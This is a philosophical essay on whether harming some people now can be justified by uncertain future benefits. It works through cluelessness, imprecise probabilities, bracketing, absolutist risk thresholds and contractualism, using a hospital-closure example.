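### Moore and Keynes on the near good

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that a good we can secure soon is usually preferable to a distant one, because we are much more likely to get it. For the same reason, he thought people usually do more good by aiming at things that concern themselves and those close to them. Jackson later argued similarly that someone who cares only about consequences may still favour his family and friends, because he can better predict what will help them.

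Moore saw that choosing an act for its near benefits requires a further assumption about its later effects. If an act does good this year but greater harm in a century, its near benefits are no reason to choose it. He suggested that an act's effects usually fade as other causes come to matter more, but he did not claim to have proved this.

In a 1904 student essay on Edmund Burke, John Maynard Keynes agreed with Burke that it is seldom right to give up a present good for a doubtful future one, because "our powers of prediction are slight, our command over results infinitesimal". He concluded that governments should be very reluctant to sacrifice large numbers of people for an end that may never come. Keynes added that the new state of affairs must be better than the old one by enough to make up for the evils of the transition.

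Keynes's last point is the fourth premise of the argument from future benefit, and it is correct however distant the benefit is. The preference for the near good is only a rule of thumb, which fails when forecasts are reliable or effects don't fade. In the 1860s, London's engineers spent years digging up streets to build sewers, with good reason to expect that the sewers would protect people for generations, as they did. In 1859, a landowner in Australia released about two dozen rabbits for hunting. He got some sport from them, but their descendants overran much of the continent.

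Keynes himself was not sure that Burke had the right attitude. Burke valued present goods such as peace and family life, and Keynes observed that great political ideals, whether or not they were delusions, had moved people more powerfully. The rule is also least attractive to people whose present is bad. A comfortable landowner would have lost little by following Burke's caution, but it would have left a slave waiting until someone could be sure that abolition would work.

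### Waiting for better evidence

Planners can often wait and learn more before deciding. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when one option can't be undone, waiting has a value that a comparison of expected benefits and harms leaves out. For example, a government that leaves a valley alone can still flood it next year, but it can't get the valley back after flooding it.

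Suppose the hospital programme has a 30 per cent chance of working and no risk of cancellation. If the planners act now, they can expect to save (0.3 × 1,000) − 100 = 200 lives on balance. Now suppose a one-year study would show for certain whether the programme will work, but the delay would reduce the number of lives it could save from 1,000 to 950. If the planners wait and go ahead only if the study shows it will work, they can expect to save 0.3 × (950 − 100) = 255 lives on balance. Waiting is better by 55 lives, even though starting now is better than never starting.

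Waiting for the study avoids 100 deaths if the programme would have failed and loses 50 lives if it would have worked, so waiting saves lives on average only if the chance of success is below two-thirds. At 90 per cent, waiting would lose a net 35 lives on average. Real studies are less useful than the one in this example because their answers are uncertain.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm, such as deaths during a year's delay that earlier action would have prevented. Defenders who want to act at once should say what harm the delay would do, and critics who want to wait should say what they expect to learn in that time.

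### Rules for stopping

If the planners can't learn enough beforehand, they can still decide when to stop, but the timing matters. In the hospital programme, all the expected deaths fall in the first five years and all the benefits come later. A rule to stop in year 8 if surgical deaths haven't fallen might save money or allow hospitals to reopen, but it would come too late to prevent any of the 100 expected deaths.

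An earlier check would lower the break-even probability much more. Suppose the programme causes 20 deaths a year for five years, and an auditor can tell from the surgeons' caseloads by the end of the second year whether it will fail. Stopping a failing programme then would limit its harm to 40 deaths. The break-even probability would fall from 0.10 to about 0.04, because the programme would cause the full 100 deaths only if it was working.

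Early signs of benefit can mislead, however. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in the United States tested this practice on patients whose heartbeats the drugs had already improved, which was the first step in how doctors expected the drugs to prevent deaths. About 750 patients took one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and a similar number took a placebo. Researchers stopped this part of the trial in April 1989 because the drugs were killing people. In the final count, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on the placebo.

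The trial could stop early because an independent board was monitoring deaths as well as heartbeats. Such boards also need rules for how often they check the results. If a drug has no effect, testing the results once at the usual 5 per cent level carries a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding one. Testing them five times as the data build up raises that chance to about 14 per cent. Trials therefore commonly require much stronger evidence to stop at an early check.

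A minister who runs a programme and also decides when to end it has reason to keep believing it will work. The planners could give the power to stop it to an auditor whose career doesn't depend on the result, and publish the rule for stopping before they close the first hospital. They could also close two hospitals as a trial before closing the rest. A revolution is harder to control this way, because nobody can order both armies to stop fighting if the prisons are no emptier by the third year.

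### Vast benefits at tiny probabilities

All these calculations assume a benefit of moderate size. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) considers a benefit so large that almost any probability of achieving it would seem to justify the harm. He estimated that the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, could support about 10²³ people at a time. By his figures, humanity loses the chance of about 100 trillion lives for every second it delays settling the supercluster.

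Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the possible lives, whereas extinction would lose all of them. He calculated that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

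He did not propose harming anyone either, but someone else could put his figures into the break-even formula. If a benefit is worth 10²³ lives, killing a million people to get it breaks even at a probability of 10⁶/10²³, or one in 100 quadrillion. No evidence could show whether the killing would raise humanity's chances by that much or lower them by the same amount, so the calculation would support both killing the million people and protecting them. Berlin had made a similar complaint about faith in a final solution to society's problems, but the problem arises even when the benefit is finite.

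Peter Singer, himself a utilitarian, warned in *The Hinge of History* (2021) that if people view present problems in terms of extinction risk, those problems can seem almost insignificant, while almost anything that improves the odds of survival can seem justified. He recalled that Marx's vision of communism had given Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes. He did not accuse anyone now concerned with extinction of wanting atrocities, but pointed out that Marx had not foreseen a regime terrorising people in his name. Singer recommended reducing the risk by means that also help people now, such as education and relief from poverty, because these do good even if the forecasts are wrong.

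Longtermists, who think that improving the far future should be a key moral priority, have answers to this. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), denies that good long-term ends justify violating others' rights. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), warns readers against feeling entitled to do whatever it takes because the stakes are so high. Both answers rely on constraints, so they address the fifth premise and not the arithmetic. They protect the million people only if the constraints still hold when the benefit is 10²³ lives.

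Longtermists also deny that their case depends on tiny probabilities. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. If he is even roughly right, governments have ample reason to work on preventing one, even if they care only about people alive today. But a person who wants to harm others for the sake of human survival must defend an estimate of how much that particular act would reduce the danger, not just an estimate of the danger itself.

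One simple response would be to ignore every probability below some threshold. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a problem with this. Suppose someone is certain to save 1,000 people, and is then offered a 99 per cent chance of saving ten times as many. Accepting seems reasonable. So does accepting the next offer, which again multiplies the number of people by ten and the probability by 0.99. After 1,000 such steps, she has about one chance in 23,000 of saving an unimaginable number of people, and otherwise she saves nobody. To avoid this outcome, she must at some point refuse a chance to save ten times as many people because it is slightly less likely to succeed, or deny that if each offer is better than the one before, the last is better than the first.

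Nobody has found a solution to the paradox that most philosophers accept. But the paradox assumes that the person choosing knows all the probabilities, and people who justify real harms by a vast future benefit don't. Astronomers who track asteroids can count them, calculate their orbits and estimate how much a new telescope would reduce the danger, so their estimate can be well founded even when the probability is small. Someone who proposes to kill a million people to secure the distant future has no similar evidence, and can't say whether the killing would improve the odds by one in 100 quadrillion, improve them by a thousandth of that, or make them worse.

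## Deciding when no probability can be defended

The break-even calculation gives the chance of success a plan needs, but it doesn't help planners who can't estimate their actual chance. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that almost everyone is in that position almost all the time, because nobody can foresee most of an act's consequences.

### Lenman's argument

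Even trivial acts change who will be alive later. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), imagines stopping on her way home to help an old woman across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them reach each place a little earlier or later than they would have, and so they delay or hurry other people. If one of those people conceives a child that day, a difference of a few seconds will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, and everything that child does is partly a result of Greaves's stopping to help.

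Over the centuries, such results will matter far more than one woman's safe crossing, and nobody can predict them. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) sets out Lenman's argument against the view that the right act is the one with the best actual consequences. If people can foresee only a tiny fraction of those consequences, they can hardly ever know whether they are acting rightly. Hitler's decision to start the Holocaust greatly changed who was born later, so a consequentialist could not know whether it was wrong. But people do know that it was wrong, so Lenman rejects consequentialism.

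Someone who has done harm could try to exploit the same ignorance. A man who shoots his neighbour could say that one of the neighbour's descendants might have become a tyrant. The neighbour's widow could reply that a descendant might have cured a terrible disease, and nobody could prove either of them wrong.

Greaves rejects Moore's suggestion that distant effects fade, and also the idea that the good and bad ones cancel out. The number of people whose existence depends on an act grows with each generation, and random effects rarely cancel out exactly. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to save or end a life, the total will be about 80 lives away from zero on average, and that distance grows as effects accumulate. Greaves accepts that, for any two acts, nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident about which will turn out better.

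### The reply from indifference

She doesn't think this should stop anyone from using expected value. For every story in which helping the old woman leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which leaving her at the kerb does. If the two stories are equally probable, they cancel out, and the difference in expected value between helping and not helping depends only on effects people can foresee, such as the woman's safety. The man who shot his neighbour can't count the imaginary tyrant in his favour, because the same kind of story would support sparing the neighbour just as well.

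Lenman had objected to this reply because it relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that people should treat possibilities as equally probable when they have no more evidence for one than for another. The rule can contradict itself. Suppose a woman has to guess the colour of a book that a friend is about to take from a shelf. Red has a probability of one half if she divides the possibilities into red and not red, but one fifth if she divides them into red, green, blue, yellow and anything else.

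Greaves answers that the contradiction refutes only the unrestricted rule. A person who knows nothing about a coin except that someone is about to toss it should surely give heads a probability of one half. Doctors who use medical trials also depend on some version of the rule, because turning a trial's results into probabilities requires an assumption about what was likely beforehand. She admits that nobody has worked out exactly when the rule is safe, but thinks it is clearly safe for stories with an exact mirror image.

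Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, concedes that nobody can defend the principle independently. But she argues that people can't reason about what to do without it, so giving it up means giving up practical rationality altogether. She compares it to inductive reasoning, which the philosopher P. F. Strawson treated as part of being rational, needing no further proof.

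Richard Yetter Chappell, a utilitarian philosopher, thinks consequentialists don't need the principle here. Saving a child has an expected value of one life saved. Anyone who wants to revise that figure must show that a distant disaster is more likely if the child lives than if the child dies, and raising the possibility of a future Hitler doesn't show this. Chappell also denies that vast unknown effects make a known benefit trivial, since they don't make the child's life worth any less.

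Chappell adds that even if people were clueless, it wouldn't follow that consequences don't matter. Suppose the gods give someone a box and tell her only that opening it will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one. She has no basis for deciding whether to open it, but she ought to care deeply about what happens. In The Journal of Ethics, Joe Slater (2026) considers a similar reply, that consequentialists can accept widespread ignorance about which acts are right and still hold that their theory is true, but he doubts it will satisfy many people. It wouldn't help a minister who wants to flood a valley, because he would have to admit that he doesn't know whether he should.

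### Real reasons on both sides

The reply from indifference fails when people have some reasons to expect one act to have much better long-term effects, other reasons to expect the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness.

Her main example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Its supporters can estimate fairly well how many children the nets will save, but saving them may also change the size of the population for generations. Some people argue that a larger population would be good, and others that the world already has too many people. The nets might also make citizens less likely to demand a proper health service from their government. These arguments aren't symmetrical, and the lack of a settled answer doesn't justify giving each side a probability of exactly one half.

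In *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, Yim argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. The line is hard to draw. Even helping an old woman across a road might make onlookers a little kinder, or make her family a little less careful about letting her go out alone. If such slight tendencies count as reasons, hardly any act is simple. Greaves could reply that the tendencies are too weak to matter, but she would then be relying on an estimate of their size, not on symmetry.

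Promises of progress are usually complex cases, because people who make them intend to change how a whole society works. In 1913 a German factory began making ammonia from nitrogen in the air. The process offered a source of cheap fertiliser, and it has since helped to feed billions of people. It also kept Germany supplied with explosives during the First World War, after the British blockade cut off nitrates from Chile. An adviser in 1913 could have found good reasons to expect both results, but no agreed way to compare them. A revolutionary faces a worse difficulty because, as Merleau-Ponty saw, other people's responses keep changing the situation he is trying to predict.

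Attempts to prevent disasters have the same problem. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) takes some examples from *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (Friederich, 2025). Reducing nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Research on new pathogens, meant to prevent pandemics, might help someone make a biological weapon.

Greaves isn't sure how much complex cluelessness should worry people. Governments face it when they decide whether to go to war or raise taxes for schools, and individuals face it when they choose a career. Most people use their judgement and aren't much troubled that it is partly arbitrary. That is reasonable for someone choosing her own career, because she will bear most of the consequences of a bad guess, but less so for a government, because the consequences fall on other people, who can fairly ask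 how it arrived at its guess.

### A range instead of a number

Suppose two research teams have assessed the hospital programme. One has studied similar closures in a country with good roads, and gives the programme a 40 per cent chance of working. The other gives it 5 per cent, because it expects experienced rural surgeons to retire instead of moving. Nobody has evidence that would show which team is right. The planners might then represent what they know with an imprecise probability, a range from 5 to 40 per cent.

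The programme causes 100 deaths. On average, it saves 50 people at the bottom of the probability range and 400 at the top, so the net result runs from a loss of 50 lives to a gain of 300. The break-even probability of 0.10 lies inside the range, so the planners can't say whether the programme would do more good than harm on average.

Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, would still choose a single number. He sees no false precision in giving a sharp best guess and adding that one is deeply uncertain about it. If the planners' best guess is 0.20, they expect a net gain of 100 lives and go ahead. Single numbers also let other people check a forecaster's accuracy against what happens, as Tetlock did. A forecaster who says only that the probability lies between 0.05 and 0.40 is much harder to score.

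But the planners may have several sensible ways to reach a best guess. Suppose the pessimistic team had said 1 per cent instead of 5. The average of 1 and 40 per cent is 20.5 per cent, which gives a net gain of 105 lives. Many forecasters prefer to multiply the two teams' odds, 1 to 99 and 2 to 3, and take the square root. That gives a probability of about 7.6 per cent and a net loss of 24 lives. Because the choice of method can determine the decision, planners should settle on one before they ask the researchers, not after seeing both answers.

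### What different rules permit

Planners who keep the whole range of probabilities need a rule for choosing between options. The most permissive rule is maximality, which allows any option unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range. Closing the hospitals is better if the probability is above 0.10, and leaving them open is better if it is below, so maximality allows both.

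Maximality can allow both options without their being equally good. If a donkey faces two equally good piles of hay, it should prefer whichever one gets an extra handful. But suppose closing the hospitals would certainly save ten more lives. The result would then range from a net loss of 40 lives to a net gain of 310, and maximality would still allow both options. Greaves uses the donkey, known as Buridan's ass, to argue that cluelessness must involve more than having to choose arbitrarily, because nobody is bothered by an arbitrary choice between equally good things.

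In her lecture slides, Greaves gives a version that allows an option only if it is best on at least one probability in the range. The two versions can give different results for a compromise. Suppose the planners could close half the hospitals, causing 55 deaths and saving 500 people if the idea works. This is never the best option, because closing all of them is better if the probability that the idea works is above 0.09, and closing none is better if it is below 0.11. But neither alternative is better across the whole range, so maximality allows the compromise and the version in the slides forbids it.

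Greaves also considers a restrictive rule, which allows an option only if no alternative is better on any probability in the range. It forbids both closing the hospitals and leaving them open, although the planners must do one or the other. She is more attracted to a rule on which an option is definitely permitted if it is best on every probability and definitely forbidden if it is best on none. If the option is best on some probabilities but not others, there is no definite answer. She thinks this rule best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable, but the planners cannot use it to decide.

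Another rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. Closing the hospitals could lose 50 lives on balance, while leaving them open loses none by comparison, so under this rule they should stay open. The rule can also favour action. If rural hospitals that can't recruit doctors might lose up to 80 lives through mistakes, leaving them open has the worse worst case. Because only the worst case counts, the hospitals in the first example would stay open even if closing them might save a million people.

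| Rule | Closing the hospitals | Leaving them open |
|---|---|---|
| Single best guess of 0.20 | Required | Forbidden |
| Maximality | Permitted | Permitted |
| Restrictive rule | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Definite only if the whole range agrees | No definite answer | No definite answer |
| Best worst case | Forbidden | Required |

Under any of these rules except the single guess, whoever sets the range has a lot of power over the decision. Suppose every researcher put the chance of success between 0.01 and 0.09. Maximality would forbid the closures, but it would allow them if the minister hired one consultant who said 0.11. Under the rule of the best worst case, opponents could block the programme by hiring one sufficiently pessimistic consultant. An independent panel could decide in advance what evidence an estimate needs to be included in the range.

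### Setting aside what nobody can judge

Kollin and colleagues propose that people should ignore, or bracket, the effects about which they are clueless and decide based on the rest. They illustrate this with the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's example of a choice between two charities. A donation can pay for bed nets, worth 10 units of value to a child who would otherwise get malaria, or grant a wish worth 1 unit to a sick child. Future generations lose 100 units if the world's resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 if the donor grants the wish, but between 0.3 and 0.8 if she buys nets, because the population may then grow.

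Granting the wish has an expected value of 6. The expected value of buying nets is between −60 and 15, so maximality allows either choice. But the uncertainty comes entirely from the future generations. If the donor leaves them out, the nets are worth 10 and the wish is worth 1, so she should buy the nets.

The proposal has two versions. The simpler one, bottom-up bracketing, considers the people affected one at a time and leaves out everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better. This can lead to a badly wrong choice. Imagine two rescue plans for a village and two towns. Plan A saves one villager and ten people in one of the towns, but nobody knows which town. Plan B saves twenty people in the other town. Plan B is certain to save twenty people and plan A only eleven. Yet for each town taken separately, it is unclear which plan is better, so bottom-up bracketing leaves out both towns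 and selects plan A because it saves the villager.

The authors therefore prefer top-down bracketing, which looks for the largest groups of people for whom one option is clearly better. In the rescue case, that group is everyone, so the method favours plan B. If there are several such groups and they favour different options, top-down bracketing gives no verdict. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) nevertheless presents the simpler version as a person-centred response to cluelessness.

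Whether bracketing can settle the hospital case depends on what is unclear. With a range of 0.05 to 0.40, the programme is clearly worse for the patients who will die on the road and clearly better for later surgical patients, 50 to 400 of whom it saves on average. Because the effect on both groups is clear, bracketing leaves nobody out and can't settle the choice. If the planners could raise the bottom of the range to 0.15, the programme would clearly save more people than it killed. Under bracketing, they could then go ahead even if nobody knew how losing the hospitals would affect the towns in a hundred years.

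Now suppose the large hospitals might become so crowded that later patients did worse. The effect on those patients could be anything from 100 more deaths to 400 fewer. Bracketing would leave them out and count only the 100 deaths on the road, so the planners should keep the hospitals open. This argument is a more precise version of Herzen's complaint.

The planners might escape this by grouping people differently. Suppose they split the later patients into those of the first decade, among whom the programme saves 120 to 200, and those of the second, among whom it could result in anything from 220 more deaths to 200 fewer. The total is unchanged, but bracketing now sets aside only the second decade. The first decade's gain outweighs the 100 deaths, so under bracketing the planners should close the hospitals. Kollin and colleagues allow the groups to be people, short episodes in people's lives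 or regions of space and time. Defenders could easily pick the grouping that suits them, so they should have to choose it before seeing the estimates.

Both versions can also rank three options in a circle, with the first above the second, the second above the third and the third above the first, because each comparison leaves out different people. Someone who follows such a ranking one step at a time may end up trading an option for a slightly worse version of it. To avoid this, the proposal first discards any plan that includes a step that is clearly worse when everyone counts, then applies bracketing to the plans that remain.

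Bracketing may also discourage people from learning. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Bracketing Cluelessness* objected that someone who ignores uncertain, high-stakes effects may never find out more about them. The paper acknowledges that its method may not always recommend gathering information, even when doing so seems sensible. A small trial could tell the hospital planners enough to count a group they had to leave out.

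### Patterns with a good record

Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, argues on statistical grounds that Lenman's objection is too pessimistic. She thinks people can have good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and so to follow strategies based on those patterns. A strategy, in her sense, can be a rule, a character trait or simply a way of doing things.

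A pattern of acts can be easier to judge than a single act. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each rescue of a drowning stranger saves one life and also has unforeseen effects, which average zero but typically add or subtract about 1,000 lives. One rescue has about a 50.04 per cent chance of doing more good than harm. A million rescues have an 84 per cent chance of doing more good than harm in total, and four million have a 98 per cent chance. The chance rises because the known benefit grows in proportion to the number of rescues, while the typical size of the total unforeseen effect grows only with its square root.

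This calculation assumes that the unforeseen effects are independent and average zero. If every rescue slightly worsened a problem such as overpopulation, the damage would grow as fast as the benefit, and more rescues would not cancel it. Burch-Brown notes that her argument applies only to events that behave as if they had an underlying probability distribution, as throws of dice do, and that people dispute which events these are. Her defence therefore answers Lenman better than it answers the worry about complex cluelessness.

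Records of similar programmes are still useful in complex cases, because they include systematic effects that have had time to appear. But the hospital planners would have to decide which record is relevant. Their programme is both a hospital merger and a cut in rural services, and such cuts may have turned out much worse than mergers. Someone who can't put a probability on the next plan to seize farms for the sake of future abundance can still look at how the Soviet one ended.

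A reformer might claim that his plan is so large that its benefits will outweigh any hidden effects. The economist Tyler Cowen suggested that cluelessness undermines only small acts. Burch-Brown replies that larger acts probably have larger hidden consequences too.

### Does ignorance favour holding back?

Not knowing the distant effects of an action is no reason for or against it when the effects of refraining are equally unknown. Nobody knows how either closing the rural hospitals or keeping them open would affect the region in a century, so the decision depends on the effects people can estimate. If the only such effect is a harm, the case for causing it fails. By contrast, a health officer's ignorance about the next century doesn't weaken her case for a quarantine, because she can estimate how many people the disease would kill this month without one.

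The original hospital case is harder, because the planners can partly estimate the benefit but can't show that it exceeds the harm. Many people would favor leaving things as they are, but that rule makes the decision depend on which hospitals the country already has, even when the evidence is the same. Suppose a second country had always had a few large hospitals, and a minister proposed to replace them with small rural ones. The same evidence would now give a range from 50 lives saved to 300 lost. An official who always left things alone would keep the rural hospitals in the first country and refuse to build them in the second.

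So uncertainty about the total doesn't by itself favour the patients who would die on the road over those who would die in surgery. Someone who thinks the first group has the stronger claim needs a moral reason, for example that the government would cause their deaths but only fail to prevent the others.

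## Who may be made to bear the harm

A comparison of expected values treats causing deaths and failing to prevent them alike, although many people think a government needs a stronger reason for causing them. As *Risk Ethics* points out, it also allows a large enough gain to one person to justify any loss to another. Nor does it distinguish between taking a risk oneself and imposing it on someone else, a difference Camus considered decisive.

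Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, first asks who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides about it. A mountaineer has all three roles. In the hospital programme, the villagers are exposed, the later surgical patients benefit, and ministers who live near a large hospital decide. Hansson then looks for combinations of roles that are ethically troubling. The villagers' position is an obvious candidate, because they did not choose the risk and most of the gain goes to other people.

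### Using people and harming them as a side effect

Suppose one pilot bombs a town because killing its people will frighten the enemy into surrendering. Another bombs an arms factory, knowing that the blast will kill just as many people in nearby houses. If everyone fled in time, the first pilot's plan would fail, but the second pilot would still destroy the factory. According to the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic moral theology, this difference matters morally. The strictest version of the doctrine forbids intentionally harming innocent people, whatever the benefit, but allows harm that is foreseen only as a side effect if the benefit is large enough.

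By this test, the planners harm the villagers as a side effect, since the surgeons would get just as much practice if every villager survived the journey. The surgeon who kills a visitor for his organs, by contrast, needs the visitor's body. Resisters who counted on German reprisals to turn the French against the occupiers likewise needed the hostages to die.

A villager's widow might ask why her husband's death should be easier to justify because it served no purpose. Defenders of the distinction answer that the surgeon treats the visitor's body as a resource for other people, a wrong the planners don't do to the villagers. That explains why the surgeon's act is worse, but it gives the widow no reason to accept the closures.

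### An absolute ban when nobody is certain

Philosophers often test rules against killing with cases in which everyone knows what will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that such rules are hard to extend to uncertain cases. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine a skier about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A woman with a rifle can stop him only by killing him. She believes she may kill a man who is trying to murder others, but may never kill an innocent man, however many lives it would save. She can't tell whether the skier knows what he is doing.

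If the ban applies whenever there is any chance that he is innocent, she may not shoot, but the same rule would stop courts from ever punishing anyone. If it applies only when she is certain that he is innocent, it will hardly ever apply. So she needs a threshold, such as a 5 per cent chance of innocence. She may not shoot if the chance is higher than that, but if it is lower she may take the ten lives into account.

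Suppose a second skier is about to bury another ten people. She gives each skier a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, independently of the other. Under her threshold, she may shoot either one, but the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8 per cent, so she may not shoot both. Courts have the same problem. If each convicted person has a 1 per cent chance of being innocent, the chance that a court has punished at least one innocent person is 63 per cent after a hundred convictions and more than 99.99 per cent after a thousand.

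*Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (Aboodi et al., 2008) replies that the paradox disappears if the ban rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object if the risk that the shooter will kill him unjustly is too high. Shooting the other skier as well doesn't raise that risk, so it gives him no further objection.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, answers this kind of reply with the example of a soldier who can end a just war and save many times more lives than he takes. Suppose the threshold for acceptable risk to an innocent person is 10 per cent. The soldier may not shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian. But he may let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10 per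 cent risk.

A defender of the threshold can avoid this result by limiting the threshold to doubt about whether an act is of the forbidden kind. The soldier doesn't know which civilians he will kill, but he is certain that they are civilians, so the threshold would not permit him to destroy a city. The defender must then judge each choice separately, as Tarsney proposes in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Tarsney admits that this has a strange consequence. The woman may shoot both skiers if she could shoot either one alone, but if her only shot would hit both, she must let twenty people die.

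It is also unclear why the threshold should be 5 per cent rather than 6. Tarsney derives a threshold of one half by assuming that no result is worse than breaking an absolute rule and none is better than fulfilling an absolute duty. His example is a man with a ticket to a match who may have promised to help a friend paint her house. If the probability that he promised is p, painting has a chance p of the best result, a duty fulfilled. Going to the match has a chance 1 − p of a lesser result, a pleasant afternoon. Once p reaches one half, painting is at least as likely as the match to reach any given level of value, so he has no reason to prefer the match. This argument makes the threshold less arbitrary, but a judge who relied on it alone could punish someone with a 49 per cent chance of being innocent. Tarsney treats one half as an upper limit, which other principles may lower.

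Tarsney also shows how hard it is to defend an absolute ban on killing innocent people while allowing small risks of doing so. Suppose someone may run a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten. Then presumably a thousand people may each do so, one person may do so a thousand times, and she may take all thousand risks at once by pressing a single button. She would then expect to kill ten innocent people and save 10,000. If she may do that, it is hard to see why she may not kill exactly ten for certain, which the ban is meant to forbid. He thinks the absolutist should object to the single button, but he finds none of the steps easy to deny.

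Huemer would give the ban a large but finite weight and multiply that weight by the probability that an act breaks the ban. If killing one innocent person is justified only by saving at least 50 lives, a 4 per cent chance of killing one is justified by saving 0.04 × 50 = 2 lives. Each skier threatens ten people, so the woman may shoot either or both, but the surgeon still may not kill the visitor to save five dying patients. This view is more workable, but even a tiny chance of a benefit as vast as Bostrom's 10²³ lives would override a finite ban.

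### A hundred villagers or a small risk for everyone

According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, contractualism, an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on their own behalf, and objections from different people can't be combined, so no number of headaches can outweigh one person's death.

Suppose the planners extend the hospital programme to a country of ten million people and can carry it out in two ways. They could close a single hospital whose machines keep 100 villagers alive. The planners know the villagers' names, and all of them are too ill to move. Or they could close small hospitals all over the country, which would raise everyone's risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Either way, they expect 100 deaths, and the programme will later save 1,000 people from the whole population.

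Whether the two plans are equally risky depends on what "risk" means. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) lists, among the word's technical meanings, both the probability of an unwanted event and the statistical expectation of such events. Both plans have the same expected number of deaths, but each villager's probability of dying under one plan is 100,000 times each citizen's under the other.

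Ex post contractualists consider the losses that people will turn out to have suffered. It is practically certain that some people will die under the second plan too, and each of them has a full complaint against death, even though nobody knows who they are. Ex ante contractualists consider each person's prospects beforehand and reduce the complaint in proportion to the chance of harm, so a 1 in 100,000 risk of death gives a person only a very weak complaint.

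*Contractualism and Social Risk* (Frick 2015) defends the ex ante view with an example about vaccines, which *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) retells. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with one paralysed leg. A second gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full recovery and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the second 9.99. A parent who cared only about her own child would choose the second. Frick argues that doctors can therefore justify it to every child, although about 1,000 will die. He would reject a vaccine that was certain to fail for 1,000 children whose names the doctors knew, because the doctors couldn't give those children the same justification.

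The table below gives the verdicts on the hospital plans, assuming that the programme works. In the last two rows, the programme shortens waits for minor treatment, a smaller benefit, instead of saving lives.

| Benefit and view | 100 named villagers die | Ten million people share the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lives saved, ex ante | Forbidden | Permitted |
| 1,000 lives saved, ex post | Permitted by a tie-break | Permitted by a tie-break |
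| Shorter waits for everyone, ex ante | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Shorter waits for everyone, ex post | Forbidden | Forbidden |

If the planners spread the risk, each citizen accepts a 1 in 100,000 chance of death for a 1 in 10,000 chance of rescue. The first plan offers the villagers no benefit, so on the ex ante view their complaint defeats it. On the ex post view, people will die whether or not the planners act, and the strongest complaints on each side are equal. Scanlon lets the number of people on each side break such ties. A contractualist who thinks it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one could deny that there is a tie and forbid both plans.

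Critics of the ex post view say it would forbid too many ordinary activities. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses a case in which ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one in a million chance of severe injury from falling debris, so about ten will be hurt. Since a severe injury is worse than going without a flight, the ex post view appears to require grounding every aircraft.

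Rüger's main objection to Frick uses a case in which a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes. Someone must choose whether he shoots at the one weak box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 strong ones, where flying glass will disfigure the people inside and lower the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If Zeta is visible in the weak box, every contractualist would protect her. But if the boxes are opaque, a shot at the weak box gives each hostage an expected value of 9.62, compared with 9.52 for shots at the others, so Frick's view favours killing whoever is in the weak box. Rüger can't see why it should matter that the boxes are opaque.

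The planners could exploit this. Suppose a medical database would show which 100 people the nationwide closures will kill. If the planners look, the ex ante view forbids the closures, and if they don't, it allows them. That would be arbitrary, because people who want the programme could make it permissible by choosing not to look. Frick excuses planners from finding out when it would be very expensive, but that doesn't excuse them from checking a database. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk instead of by what people happen to know, so that planners wouldn't benefit from staying ignorant. Rüger doubts that objective probabilities exist. A simpler remedy is to require planners to find out whatever they reasonably can before they choose.

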